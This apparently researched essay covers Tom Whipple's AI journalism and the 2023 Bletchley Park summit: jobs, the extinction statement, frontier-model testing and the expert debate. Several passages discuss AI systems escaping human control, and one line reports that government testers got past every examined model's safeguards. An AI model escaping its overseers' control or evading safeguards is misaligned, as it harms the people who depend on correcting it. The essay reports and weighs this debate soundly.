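# Tom Whipple's reporting on the 2023 Bletchley Park AI Safety Summit

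## Tom Whipple's writing on AI before the summit

The first international AI Safety Summit took place on 1 and 2 November 2023 at Bletchley Park, the country house where British codebreakers worked during the Second World War. Rishi Sunak's government hosted it, and 28 countries and the European Union agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, a statement about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI).

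Tom Whipple was science editor of The Times of London from 2012 to 2024, including during the summit, and is now a science correspondent and columnist there. He studied mathematics and then computing at Churchill College, Cambridge, and joined the paper in 2006. Grimaldi's *A Day in the Life of Tom Whipple* traces his route to the science editor job through freelancing, a newspaper in Sri Lanka, and the foreign desk and features pages of The Times. AI was a small part of his work. He spent most mornings on embargoed stories, which cover findings that journalists see before a scientific journal publishes them, and his longer pieces ranged from the redefinition of the kilogram to sausages grown in a laboratory. Whipple also advises the Science Media Centre, a London organisation that puts journalists in touch with scientists. Its *Governance* page lists him in an advisory group that guides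 the staff and meets three times a year.

In November 2020 Whipple told students at Imperial College London that readers take science better as a feature than as hard news, and urged them to humanise a story, as Cullen reported in *A conversation with Tom Whipple, Science editor of the Times*. Answering a questionnaire from the Academy of Medical Sciences about reporting on medicines, he gave his test of expertise as "Decent university, PhD in relevant discipline". If a critic thinks a new paper is rubbish, he puts the criticism at the bottom of the story, perhaps with a flag at the top, and he drops the story if the criticism is really compelling. These rules suit news about a published study, but forecasts about AI seldom come with a study to check, and in 2023 people who passed Whipple's test of expertise disagreed sharply about them.

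Two of Whipple's pre-summit articles on AI are freely available in full. *Probably the smartest brain in Britain* (2018) profiles Demis Hassabis, the former chess prodigy who co-founded the AI company DeepMind, and reports that he thought AI's ethical problems were manageable and its promise greater than its dangers. *The future is AI* (2023) discusses jobs at length. Only the title, byline and date of Whipple's *How does AI threaten us* (2023) are openly available. Searches found no article on AI under Whipple's byline from the weeks of the summit.

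### The article of February 2023

"The future is AI — but will it allow humans to play a part?" appeared online on 3 February 2023 and in print the next day, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that writes fluent prose. The line under the headline presents automation as leading either to a revolution at work to which people adapt or to a world in which they become "third-class citizens".

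Whipple opens with Rebecca DeWald, a translator with a doctorate in translation studies who used to translate a fast-fashion brand's website into German. The company switched to machine translation and kept DeWald on to check and standardise the output. Translation software learns from sentences paired with good translations, so every caption DeWald corrected could be used to train the program further. "What it meant, actually, was that us humans were training a machine," DeWald told Whipple. Whipple himself adds that this machine was going to replace her.

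Nicki Bone, who chairs the board of a professional institute for translators and interpreters, said that translators now often edit a machine's first draft, which lets them get through many more words in an hour but earns them much less for each. Some accept this arrangement, and others refuse it on principle. Bone called the trade a microcosm of the world in general, and Whipple presents it as an early warning for law, accountancy and medicine. But Bone also compared AI to the accountant's calculator and the farmer's tractor, thought it as likely to bring benefit as harm, and said that nothing could ever completely replace the human mind.

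Whipple reports that most economists would side with Bone. Lift attendants, typists and scythe makers all lost their work to machines, and no lasting unemployment followed. Whipple retells an anecdote popular with technology optimists, in which the economist Milton Friedman, travelling abroad, asks why labourers on a road are digging with shovels. When his host replies that it keeps up employment, Friedman asks why they aren't given spoons. The modern example is Papercup, a British company whose software dubs videos into other languages in a synthetic voice while a human linguist checks the result. Its chief executive, Jesse Shemen, told Whipple that 99.9 per cent of video and audio content exists in a single language, because traditional dubbing is too slow and laborious to do in bulk. Whipple concludes that Papercup takes hardly any work from linguists and actors, since nobody was going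 to pay them to dub those videos.

Whipple uses the Papercup case to support a broader point than it can. The case shows that cheap automation can create work that nobody did before, but it has no bearing on DeWald's old job, which someone was paid to do until a program took over the first draft.

ChatGPT works by predicting a likely continuation of a text, based on the writing it was trained on. Whipple jokes that if history is treated the same way, the most likely next sentence is "relax, it will be fine". But Whipple then asks whether this time is different, because machines are taking the better jobs that displaced workers used to move into. The historical argument depends on those jobs, so if AI can do them too, the record of the scythe and the typewriter is a poor guide. Whipple also grants that the Luddites, the English textile workers who smashed machines in the early nineteenth century,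 had a point from their own perspective, if not from that of the economy.

Whipple uses a blog post by Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, to present the case that things really are different. Altman expected programs to read legal documents and give medical advice within five years, to work on assembly lines and perhaps serve as companions within a decade, and to do almost everything, including scientific discovery, in the decades after that. Machines would help design better machines, which would speed up the process. In Whipple's summary, Altman predicts that the value of labour will fall to nearly nothing. Income would then go to the owners of machines and companies, and Whipple borrows the language of Marxism to say that power would shift from labour to capital. Altman warned that unless public policy changes, "most people will end up worse off than they are today". He proposed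 taxing wealth instead of income and sharing out the proceeds. The scheme would grow into a universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody whether they work or not.

Whipple presents Altman's job as his qualification for making these forecasts, reasonably, since few people had a closer view of the technology. But the job is also a reason for caution, because the head of an AI company gains when investors and customers believe that AI will soon do almost everything. The article does not mention that interest, although in the questionnaire on medical reporting Whipple named conflicts of interest as a reason to trust some organisations more than others.

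Besides pay, Whipple lists self-worth and human dignity among the things at stake. He quotes Jerry Kaplan, a computer scientist at Stanford University whom he calls a definite techno-sceptic. Kaplan imagines the balance of power changing gradually and unnoticed, until people learn "who is the farmer and who is the farmed". He fears that people could end up like farm animals, comfortable and safe only for as long as that suits somebody else, while believing that they were still in charge. Whipple adds a gentler picture of his own, in which people make themselves the pets of computers.

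"Mulberries," replied Stephen Cave, director of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence at Cambridge, "they'll be the last ones to fall." When he spoke to Whipple in early 2023, robots still broke eggs when they tried to pick them up, and farmers still needed people to gather soft fruit. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec had noticed that computers reach adult standards in intelligence tests or draughts fairly easily but struggle to match the perception and movement of a one-year-old child, a pattern known as Moravec's paradox.

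Whipple reasons from Moravec's paradox that if robots cannot beat people at every manual task, there is no reason to expect them to win at every intellectual one. That does not follow, because Moravec observed that intellectual tasks are the easier ones for a computer. A machine that crushes the mulberries it picks may still draft a good contract. The paradox therefore offers very little comfort to the lawyers and accountants with whom the article began, though it offers some to fruit pickers.

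Cave's other argument, that people often want a service from a person, is stronger because it would hold even if machines had no limits. Restaurants employ waiters even though a conveyor belt could carry food to the table, and many people recoil from the thought of robots in care homes. "We value our interactions with other human beings, and we value authenticity," said Cave, who did not expect that to change. A government report that Whipple cites without naming reached a similar conclusion, which it called the "AI paradox": the more jobs AI takes over, the more human the remaining jobs become. Altman's prediction was about pay, and the argument leaves open what these jobs would pay and how many there would be.

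Cave was much gloomier about the short term. He told Whipple that periods in which large parts of a population lose their work have brought civil unrest, civil wars, world wars and the rise of fascism and communism, and that it is no help to tell people all will be well in a hundred years. He gave the example of American lorry drivers. If automation put three million of them out of work, he said, "the Trumpism we've seen will be nothing". This is the most serious objection in the article to the economists' reassurance, and it is consistent with their reading of history. Employment may well recover in the end, as it did after earlier waves of machinery, but the people who lose their jobs and the rest of society still have to live through the years in between.

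Whipple closes on a milder note with DeWald, now a literary translator, whose recent work included translating Andrey Kurkov's *Diary of an Invasion* into German. She sometimes uses AI for a first draft and regards the editing as the real work. The last quotation comes from ChatGPT. Its first answer to a request for comment was bland, so Whipple asked for something scarier and received a paragraph about unemployment and the "cold, mechanical grasp of automation". The paragraph is worthless as evidence about the future because Whipple had requested its tone, and he presents it as a joke. The article ends with his advice to plant some mulberry trees.

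The whole article is about work, income and the status of humans alongside capable machines. Nobody in it predicts that AI will kill anyone. Whipple comes closest to raising that possibility when he quotes, in passing, the mission statement of Cave's centre, which predicts that powerful AI will turn out either better or worse for people than anything before it.

### Existential risk and the statement of 30 May 2023

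Four months later, extinction was on the front pages. An existential risk is the risk that humanity dies out or permanently loses control of its future, so the term includes outcomes that people survive. The scholarly history *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* similarly includes dangers whose moral significance is comparable to or greater than that of human extinction. The Economist's *What are the chances of an AI apocalypse?* defines existential risks more simply, as threats to humanity as a species rather than to individuals.

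Much of the concern about AI is about loss of control, where people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard textbook on AI, has worked on the problem for a decade. In testimony published by the Center for Human-Compatible AI as *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*, he asked how people can permanently keep power over entities that will eventually become more powerful than they are. Kaplan's image of the farmer and the farmed describes much the same problem. If that reversal were permanent, it would count as an existential catastrophe even if every human were alive and well fed, but in his article Whipple treats it only as a matter of dignity.

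On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit organisation in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn* (Roose, 2023). They included Altman, Hassabis and Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio also signed. They had shared a Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for work on neural networks with Yann LeCun of Meta, who had not signed.

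The sentence was deliberately short. Dan Hendrycks, the centre's director, told Roose that a long list of proposed measures would have diluted the message, and that the aim was to unite experts who disagreed about the dangers and remedies. He also described the statement as a "coming-out" for people in the industry who had voiced such fears only in private. According to its preamble, the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was also meant to make it widely known that a growing number of experts took the most severe risks seriously.

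The statement was so short that a signature revealed little about what the signatory believed. It contains no estimate of probability and no account of how the disaster would happen. Bruce Schneier, a well-known writer on computer security, signed it and then objected to the headlines. In *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, he explained that he did not think AI threatened humanity with extinction. He had read the sentence as a comparison with pandemics and nuclear war, "a risk worth taking seriously, but not something to panic over". The list of names is therefore good evidence that worry about advanced AI had spread to the top of the field, but weak evidence of how likely the signatories thought extinction was.

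The Times ran a front-page report headlined "AI pioneers fear extinction". It said some computer scientists feared that a super-intelligent AI with interests at odds with those of humans "could supplant, or unwittingly destroy us". *Cooking the Books 1*, a hostile column in the Socialist Standard, quotes the report but gives no byline, so there is no basis for crediting the words to Whipple. The column objected that no super-intelligent AI existed, which made the danger remote.

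Roose reported that other sceptics thought AI too immature to threaten humanity's existence and worried more about biased and incorrect answers from systems already in use. In the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), Hendrycks named malicious use, misinformation and disempowerment as immediate risks, but asked governments and industry to confront the possible threat from future systems as well.

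Whipple's "How does AI threaten us — and can we make it safe?" appeared in The Times on 3 June 2023, four days after the statement.

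## The government's agenda and the Frontier AI Taskforce, June to October 2023

Searches found no article on AI under Whipple's byline dated between 4 June and 31 October 2023, but this is weak evidence that he wrote none, because most of The Times's archive is behind a paywall. Government papers and other reporters' accounts describe how the summit's agenda took shape, but not Whipple's view of it.

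### How the summit got its subject

On 24 May, before the extinction statement of 30 May appeared, Sunak discussed existential risk with the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. A forum post, *Rishi Sunak mentions existential threats in talk with OpenAI*, quotes the official account of the meeting, which lists risks "ranging from disinformation and national security, to existential threats". The account doesn't indicate how likely anyone at the meeting thought existential threats were. It does include the government's general position that AI would succeed only if the public trusted it, and that rules should stay flexible enough to keep up with the technology.

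Sunak announced the summit on 7 June, during a visit to Washington. The Financial Times called it a "global AI regulation summit" in a headline that day, which *AI Safety Summit 2023* on Kris Yotam's wiki lists among its references. In a written statement of 19 September, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2023), ministers used softer language, promising a meeting on "the safe use of AI" with countries, technology organisations, academics and civil society.

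The summit was to focus on "frontier AI", the government's term for general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones available at the time. A model can therefore be at the frontier one year and well behind it the next. The term also excludes many other systems, such as a program that only sorts job applications, which can still treat people unfairly. Much of the later argument about the summit was over the decision to leave such systems out.

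Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative for the summit, defended the choice to MPs on 8 November. According to the parliamentary transcript, he said that OpenAI had finished GPT-4, the model behind the paid version of ChatGPT, in the summer of 2022, at a rumoured training cost of about $60 million. He expected companies to release models in 2024 that had cost 10 to 100 times as much, which would mean $600 million to $6 billion each. He said he could think of no comparable moment in his 12 years of investing in new technology.

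This is a good argument for holding a summit in 2023 instead of waiting. It is a weaker argument about danger, because Clifford's spending figures don't show what the money would buy. The Centre for Future Generations partly addressed the danger by pointing out that frontier models can behave in unexpected and sometimes dangerous ways. It too relied on a forecast of growth. Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who by then ran the AI company Inflection, expected Inflection to train models 100 times larger than the most advanced of the day within 18 months. Like Altman, he had a commercial interest in being believed. The centre accepted that policymakers should not neglect older kinds of AI, but thought the newer kind was different enough to deserve its own meeting.

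Ministers also wanted the industry to grow. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, began her report to the Commons after the summit by calling the British AI sector the third largest in the world. Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Summit* (2023) records her claim that the number of AI companies basing themselves in Britain had risen by 688 per cent in under a decade. Safety and growth are compatible if people adopt only technology they trust, but they conflict when a safety measure would slow down a company that the government hopes to attract. In 2023 the government mostly avoided that conflict by asking companies for voluntary commitments.

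### Sunak's speech of 26 October

Six days before the summit, Sunak gave a speech on AI at the Royal Society in London. He began his account of the dangers with misuse, warning that AI could make chemical and biological weapons easier to build and could help terrorists spread fear and criminals carry out cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. He ended with loss of control, which he presented as the most unlikely and extreme case, and quoted the extinction statement from May in support.

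Sunak immediately qualified the warning. He said that people did not need to lose sleep over this risk now and that some experts believed it would never happen. He argued for acting anyway because the consequences would be so serious if those experts were wrong. That reasoning can justify spending public money on research even if the probability is low, but it does not determine how much to spend or how to weigh the risk against present harms that are certain. Sunak offered no estimate that would help with either.

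The Independent's headline, "Extinction risk from AI on same scale as nuclear war, Sunak warns", omitted the qualifications. It also turned the May statement's point about priority into a claim about scale, the kind of reading Schneier had already complained about.

Despite the talk of catastrophe, Sunak proposed no new law. He said Britain would not rush to regulate, since it made little sense to write laws for something nobody yet fully understood. He thought governments should first learn to test the models themselves. At the time, only the companies that built the most advanced systems were checking them, and Sunak argued that they should not be left to mark their own homework.

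Harish Tayyar Madabushi, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, found the promise not to rush "comforting", but for a different reason. In reactions collected by the Science Media Centre, he argued that it would be premature to base regulation on "perceived existential threats" when researchers disagreed so much about them, and he named Yann LeCun among the doubters. He was worried about AI already being misused for fake news and fraud. Expert disagreement is a fair objection to a law that assumes one side is right, but a much weaker one to testing, which is one of the few ways to settle any of the dispute.

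Another expert in the same collection disputed that large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, cost too much for most people to build, saying that many open-source tools were available and developers were making such models fairly cheaply. This complicates Sunak's plan, because government testers can examine models before release if a handful of companies control all the powerful ones. Once a developer publishes a model for anyone to download and modify, test results apply only to the version the testers saw, and nobody can recall the copies.

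Critics have continued to accuse politicians of fearing an imaginary machine since Sunak's government ended. In spiked's *Andy the NPC is clueless about AI* (2026), Andrew Orlowski mocks the current prime minister for wanting to save the world from "a killer AI that doesn't exist". The Socialist Standard wrote something similar in 2023.

### The Taskforce at work

The body that was to do the testing already existed. In June the government had appointed Ian Hogarth, a technology entrepreneur and investor, to chair what it then called the Foundation Model Taskforce. Its press release, *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, announced an initial £100 million and compared the new team to the Vaccine Taskforce, which had secured Britain's Covid-19 vaccines. Like the Vaccine Taskforce, the team would have delegated authority so that it could move faster than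 an ordinary part of a department. The comparison fitted the job itself less well, because the Vaccine Taskforce had a product to buy and could tell when it had succeeded, while Hogarth's team had to work out what a dangerous model would look like before it could test for one.

In April 2023, Hogarth had argued in the Financial Times for slowing the race towards what he called "God-like AI". As chair, he set out to build the capacity inside government for safety research that only the industry had been able to do until then. In TIME's *Ian Hogarth*, he calls the £100 million the largest investment in AI safety by any state. The sum was still small by the companies' standards. TIME converts it to $126 million, which was roughly twice the rumoured cost of training GPT-4 but about a fifth of the lowest cost that Clifford's forecast implied for a single model in 2024. The Taskforce could afford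 to examine frontier models but had no prospect of building one, so it depended on the companies for access.

Sunak said in June that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic would give Britain early or priority access to their models for safety research. The promise was voluntary, and no law obliged a company to hand over a model by a certain date or to delay a release if the testers found something alarming. Perrigo (2023) reported in *Inside the U.K.'s AI Safety Summit* that details were still scarce when the summit ended.

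The team's first progress report, on 7 September, introduced the name Frontier AI Taskforce. It put the researchers' combined experience at more than 50 years and named outside partners, including the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the extinction statement. The second report, on 30 October, put the combined experience at 150 years. This shows quick recruitment, especially on government pay, but the measure can make a team look stronger than it is, because a few senior researchers can account for most of the total. It also does not measure how many models the team had tested or how thoroughly.

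On 12 September Hogarth gave evidence to a House of Lords inquiry, recorded in the Communications and Digital Committee's *Large language models* (2023). The other witnesses were Jean Innes, chief executive of the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI; Neil Lawrence, professor of machine learning at Cambridge; and Ben Brooks of Stability AI. Stability AI is best known for releasing its image-generating models openly, the kind of release that a scheme of private access before launch handles least well.

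The Taskforce became the AI Safety Institute at the summit. Connected by Data's *Data Policy Digest* (2023) records that the launch came with agreements to work with a new American counterpart and the government of Singapore. In February 2025 the government renamed it the AI Security Institute and focused it more on crime and national security, excluding bias and freedom of speech from its work. The institute's Frontier AI Trends Report of December 2025 found that the leading models could complete about half of its apprentice-level cyber-security tasks, up from about a tenth in early 2024. Its testers had also got around the safeguards of every system they examined, though some newer models took them far longer.

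## The summit, the Bletchley Declaration and what experts made of them

On 1 November the delegates at Bletchley Park held eight roundtable discussions and agreed to the Declaration. The next day ministers continued their talks while Sunak chaired a smaller meeting on testing with friendly governments and AI companies. Searches found no article under Whipple's byline on the summit or its results.

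### What the governments agreed

The Declaration begins with AI's benefits and with systems already in use. Its signatories accepted that fairness, bias, privacy and human oversight need attention, then turned to frontier models, which they thought could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through deliberate misuse or through unintended problems of control, where a system does something other than what people meant. They were most worried about cyber-security and biotechnology. The text, which the forum post *The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety* reproduces, does not contain the words "existential" or "extinction". Sunak had publicly quoted the extinction statement six days before the summit, so the governments agreed to a milder description of the danger than their host had given.

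The signatories also set an agenda, which Connected by Data quotes in its digest of the summit. They would identify "AI safety risks of shared concern" together and then build "respective risk-based policies" at home, with each country free to decide its own. They also promised to support an international network of research on frontier AI safety, but they set no limit on what a company may build and no penalty for a government that does nothing.

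Matt Clifford, Sunak's representative, told MPs on 8 November that the Declaration was a communiqué that created no formal obligations "beyond it being a public statement" (Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2023). He said the negotiators had to keep it fairly general, but it was the first shared account of what frontier AI is, which had been contentious beforehand, and both the United States and China had signed it. He admitted that in the summer his team would probably have been happy just to get AI safety onto the international agenda. The summit did well by that low standard, but the value of such a general text depends almost entirely on what governments do afterwards.

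They agreed to commission a "State of the Science" report, with Yoshua Bengio as chair. Clifford compared it, with some hesitation, to the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses climate research for governments. Each of the 28 countries would nominate experts without large commercial interests, and the panel would summarise existing research without making recommendations. Aaron Bell, a Conservative member of the committee, asked whether the report would be out of date as soon as 28 people had agreed on it. Clifford replied that this was why the next summit would come after six months instead of twelve. He hoped the report would appear just before the next generation of models.

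Clifford also counted the promise of two more summits as an achievement, because it would oblige governments to come back and account for their progress. Britain had proposed both as safety summits, but he told Bell that the hosts would decide. Neither summit had "safety" in its title. According to PrivacyTools' *AI Safety Summit*, South Korea held the AI Seoul Summit on 21 and 22 May 2024, and France held the AI Action Summit on 10 and 11 February 2025.

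### The agreement on testing

The companies agreed to their part on the second day. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists the governments as Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Clifford counted nine developers, presumably because Google owns DeepMind.

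Clifford said the companies had agreed to work with governments to test their next models for the most extreme risks before releasing them. He thought OpenAI had acted responsibly in spending six months testing GPT-4, mostly with its own staff, but he gave two reasons for not leaving testing to the companies. First, a private company lacks a security service's knowledge of the worst cyber and biological threats, so it cannot test for them properly. Second, OpenAI could wait six months in 2022 because it had no serious competitor, whereas a company with rivals close behind would now lose customers with each month of testing.

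If competition tempts a company to cut short its own tests, it will also tempt the company to hurry the government's, and the agreement was not legally binding. When Dawn Butler, a Labour member of the committee, pressed Clifford on this, he conceded that the companies could in theory "renege and walk away from it tomorrow", though he believed they had entered into it in good faith.

Clifford's principle was that governments should get a model in whatever form the public would get it. If people will use it only through a chatbot, the testers can use a chatbot. If customers will be able to fine-tune it (train it further on their own data), the testers need to try that too, because a customer might train it to do harm. A model that anyone may download needs testing in full. The British government had therefore not asked companies for the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of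 systems they keep on their own computers. This rule is sensible for misuse by ordinary customers, but it deals less well with theft of the weights, or with a model that causes trouble inside the company before any customer has seen it.

China signed the Declaration and joined the work on the science report but not the testing agreement. Clifford denied there had been a quarrel. He said the organisers had always planned that session for governments with shared values and long-standing security ties, and that Chinese and Western AI companies did not serve each other's customers anyway. Bell pointed out that this could change. Clifford hoped standards would converge over time but thought China was unlikely ever to come under the same testing regime.

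### The argument over existential risk

Some experts thought the summit had started from a false premise. Noel Sharkey, an emeritus professor of AI and robotics at Sheffield, had already rejected the extinction statement in the spring, writing in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to a statement on the existential threat of AI* that "there is no existential threat or any evidence for one". He thought most of the risk came from people who believed the hype, and he pointed to systems used in policing, job interviews and airport surveillance that were inaccurate and prejudiced against people of colour.

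Unlike the other side, Sharkey could point to actual failures. That settles little, because machines that nobody has built yet could not have left a record of harm. Nicole Wheeler, a microbiologist at the University of Birmingham, argued in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the UK AI Safety Summit* that harms on the scale under discussion "can't be addressed after they have occurred". That is a good reason to act early if there is some ground for thinking the harm possible, but otherwise it would justify precautions against anything. Clifford offered a partial reason to think so, telling MPs that developers know a more expensive model will be more capable, but that nobody can tell beforehand what it will be able to do. This supports uncertainty about future models more than alarm, and Clifford himself considered the risk of misuse from the models of 2023 relatively low.

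Stuart Russell wanted much more than the summit delivered. He held that developers must build safety into a system from the start rather than add it afterwards. Shortly before the summit, Bengio called on developers to show that their approach was safe before training a model and again before releasing it. The blog post *On the UK Summit* quotes Russell agreeing: "if they cannot do that, they cannot build or deploy their systems. Full stop."

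Under the testing agreement, a company builds what it likes and government testers then look for faults. If they find none, either the model is safe or they did not look in the right place, and they may be unable to tell which. Russell would instead put the burden of proof on the company, as regulators do with makers of medicines.

In 2023 nobody knew what such a proof would consist of. Emran Mian, the senior civil servant who appeared beside Clifford, told MPs that there was still a lot to learn about how to evaluate a model, and that much of the work shown at the summit had not been peer reviewed. Russell's rule would therefore have stopped the most advanced projects, at least for a time. That was a very serious objection for a government that was also courting AI companies, but Russell would hardly count it as one, since in his view a company that can't show its system is safe has no business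 building it.

Other critics cared less about whether the extreme risks were real than about who had chosen the subject. The title of Connected by Data's *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”* (2023) sums up the open letter that more than 100 organisations, experts and campaigners sent Sunak on 30 October. Connected by Data organised the letter with the Open Rights Group and the Trades Union Congress, the federation of British trade unions. Signatories included Amnesty International, Mozilla and the American union federation AFL-CIO.

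In the full text, published by the TUC, the signatories call the summit a closed event that is "overly focused on speculation about the remote 'existential risks'" of systems built by the companies that want to shape the rules. They contrast these risks with "being fired from your job by algorithm" or being unfairly refused credit because of a postcode. Whipple's February article was also about work, but the translators in it feared that a machine would replace them, while the unions were complaining about machines that already managed and dismissed people. Kate Bell of the TUC said that working people had yet to get a seat at the table.

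*Rival powers agree that AI poses new risks* (2023) gives some practical grounds for the complaint about the guest list. It reports that participants from outside government learned of their invitations a month or less before the summit, when a British visa took three weeks on average. This favoured people who lived nearby or whose employers could pay for travel at short notice, and made attendance hardest for people from poorer countries.

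Mian thought the press had exaggerated the exclusion. He pointed to the published list of civil society groups that attended, and said they did not all belong to one side of the argument. Alina Patelli, a computer scientist at Aston University, thought it wise to limit the summit to about 100 people so that they could have a productive conversation. Both replies have some merit. But the signatories had called civil society's involvement "selective and limited", not absent, and the list doesn't show how much influence those groups had over the agenda.

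Wheeler also defended the narrow scope. Two days could not cover every safety problem, she said, so it made sense to focus on issues that had emerged suddenly, had received little attention and needed international action. Her one misgiving was that the government had moved from talking about "foundation models", meaning any large model that people can adapt to many tasks, to talking only about frontier models. Since the frontier keeps moving, rules tied to it could relax for a capable model as soon as a better one came out, even though the older model would be just as dangerous. She added that a biological design tool might run on a personal computer and never come near the frontier of general-purpose AI. Wheeler took catastrophic risk seriously, which makes her objections harder to dismiss than the charge that the whole subject was a distraction.

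Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of data and AI on society, objected to Sunak's promise not to rush to regulate, because researchers had been documenting AI's effects for more than a decade. Until proper regulation arrived, he wanted companies to take responsibility for all harms, "not just those at the frontier". Sunak's argument for waiting did not apply to a program that sorts job applications, because researchers understood the faults of such programs quite well.

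Several critics suspected that fear of future AI suited the industry. In *King's researchers comment on the outcomes of the UK AI Safety Summit* (2023), Peta Masters of King's College London worried that the leading developers had an interest in mystifying non-specialists and overclaiming. Damini Satija, who led work on algorithms at Amnesty International UK, said the agenda "clearly favours the interests of the tech industry". She noted that Sunak had praised AI the week before as a way to catch benefit fraudsters, but had not mentioned research on how such systems discriminate.

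AI companies have a commercial interest in such fears, and they also gain if politicians discuss next year's product instead of the one on sale. But this motive does not make the fears false, and it cannot explain why Russell and Bengio, both university professors, shared them. The two men were asking for rules that would have cost the companies far more than anything agreed at Bletchley. Commercial interest explains the summit's outcome better than it explains the fears, since the industry left with promises it could break and no new law on the products it was already selling.

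Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, sorted the people arguing about AI into three camps in the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*. The last name suggests people who treat AI as a set of security problems to manage. Martin conceded that the summit was easy to mock, but thought it had moved the world forward. He attributed some of the cynicism to the British state's damaged reputation, and said that a similar event under Tony Blair in 1998 would have been met with fanfare.

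One of the experts whose reactions the University of Oxford collected reached much the same verdict. This expert's worries included disinformation, biased public services, cyber-attacks and easier access to biochemical weapons, with killer robots not at the top of the list. The expert said that each problem needed a different solution and that the existing technology giants must not capture the conversation, but that "Bletchley was a good start". On this view, people can test whether a model would be useful to a terrorist without first settling the argument about extinction. That is probably the best defence of the testing agreement, though it does little for people who have lost a job to a faulty algorithm and would not satisfy Russell.

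### Did extreme risks crowd out present harms?

The open letter implies that attention to extinction takes attention away from discrimination. Present harms were, however, discussed at the summit. Clifford told MPs that he regarded bias as a safety risk and that the agenda included sessions on what happens as AI spreads through society. The new AI Safety Institute opened one of these sessions by demonstrating a model that gave less ambitious advice when cues suggested that the person asking was working class. Mian said that the supposed split between civil society groups worried about present-day risks and companies worried about existential ones had been "massively oversold".

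Greg Clark, the committee's chair, pressed the officials on what Britain was actually doing about AI policy. The American government had issued a broad executive order on AI in the week of the summit. A draft that followed it would require every federal agency to appoint a chief AI officer within 60 days, and it set detailed requirements for AI in policing, immigration, education and housing. Vice-President Kamala Harris had also announced that the American safety institute would give regulators technical guidance on matters such as discrimination by algorithms. Mian said it was too early to say whether the British institute would do the same.

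Clark contrasted this with Britain's standard for recording how public bodies use algorithms. The government had proposed it in 2021, and it was still voluntary. Public bodies had published six reports under it, and the government's main policy paper on AI did not mention it. The government also had not introduced an AI bill, although the committee had recommended one. Mian answered that existing regulators could deal with present harms and that none had shown that it lacked the powers.

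The comparison weakens the simplest version of the critics' claim. The United States worked on frontier models and present harms in the same week, so a government can do both. Britain began neglecting its transparency standard before ministers turned to extinction, which suggests that reluctance to regulate was a bigger cause. The institute's funding is also weak evidence for the claim, because nobody showed that the money would otherwise have gone to work on bias. Mian said that the £100 million covered that financial year and the next, and that funding would continue at the same level until the end of the decade. When the institute dropped bias from its remit in 2025, the government was turning towards crime and national security.

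The claim could still be true in a subtler form, because a government that hosts a famous AI summit looks busy, and voters may then be less likely to notice that it has done little about the systems that decide on their loans and benefits. Neither side offered evidence on this. The letter gave examples of harm but didn't show that anyone had stopped working on them because of the summit. The officials responded with an agenda and a guest list, which don't measure what happened to policy.

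### The dispute since Bletchley

Just before the Seoul summit in May 2024, 25 scientists, including Hinton and Russell, argued that governments had done too little since Bletchley, and the University of Oxford (2024) quoted the complaint that sandwich shops faced more regulations than AI companies. The argument reached a far larger public in autumn 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher resigning from Anthropic, accused the leading companies of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew more than 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon, put the chance of human extinction within a decade above 10 per cent, and said the company still had no plan for keeping superintelligence under control. Some readers took this for marketing ahead of Anthropic's stock market flotation, and Ball,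 in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, says the industry itself has imposed the extinction story. That suspicion fits less well with two people who worked at the British institute. David Krueger, who helped to set it up, told Mattila, in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?*, that extinction was "more likely than not" unless governments changed course. Geoffrey Irving, its former chief scientist, puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 per cent and wants a pause in development. The extinction statement and Sunak's speech both left out such estimates, which are personal judgements rather than measurements. Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, says his figure is not precise and reflects how many basic questions remain open, which he does not expect experts to settle until it is too late to change course.
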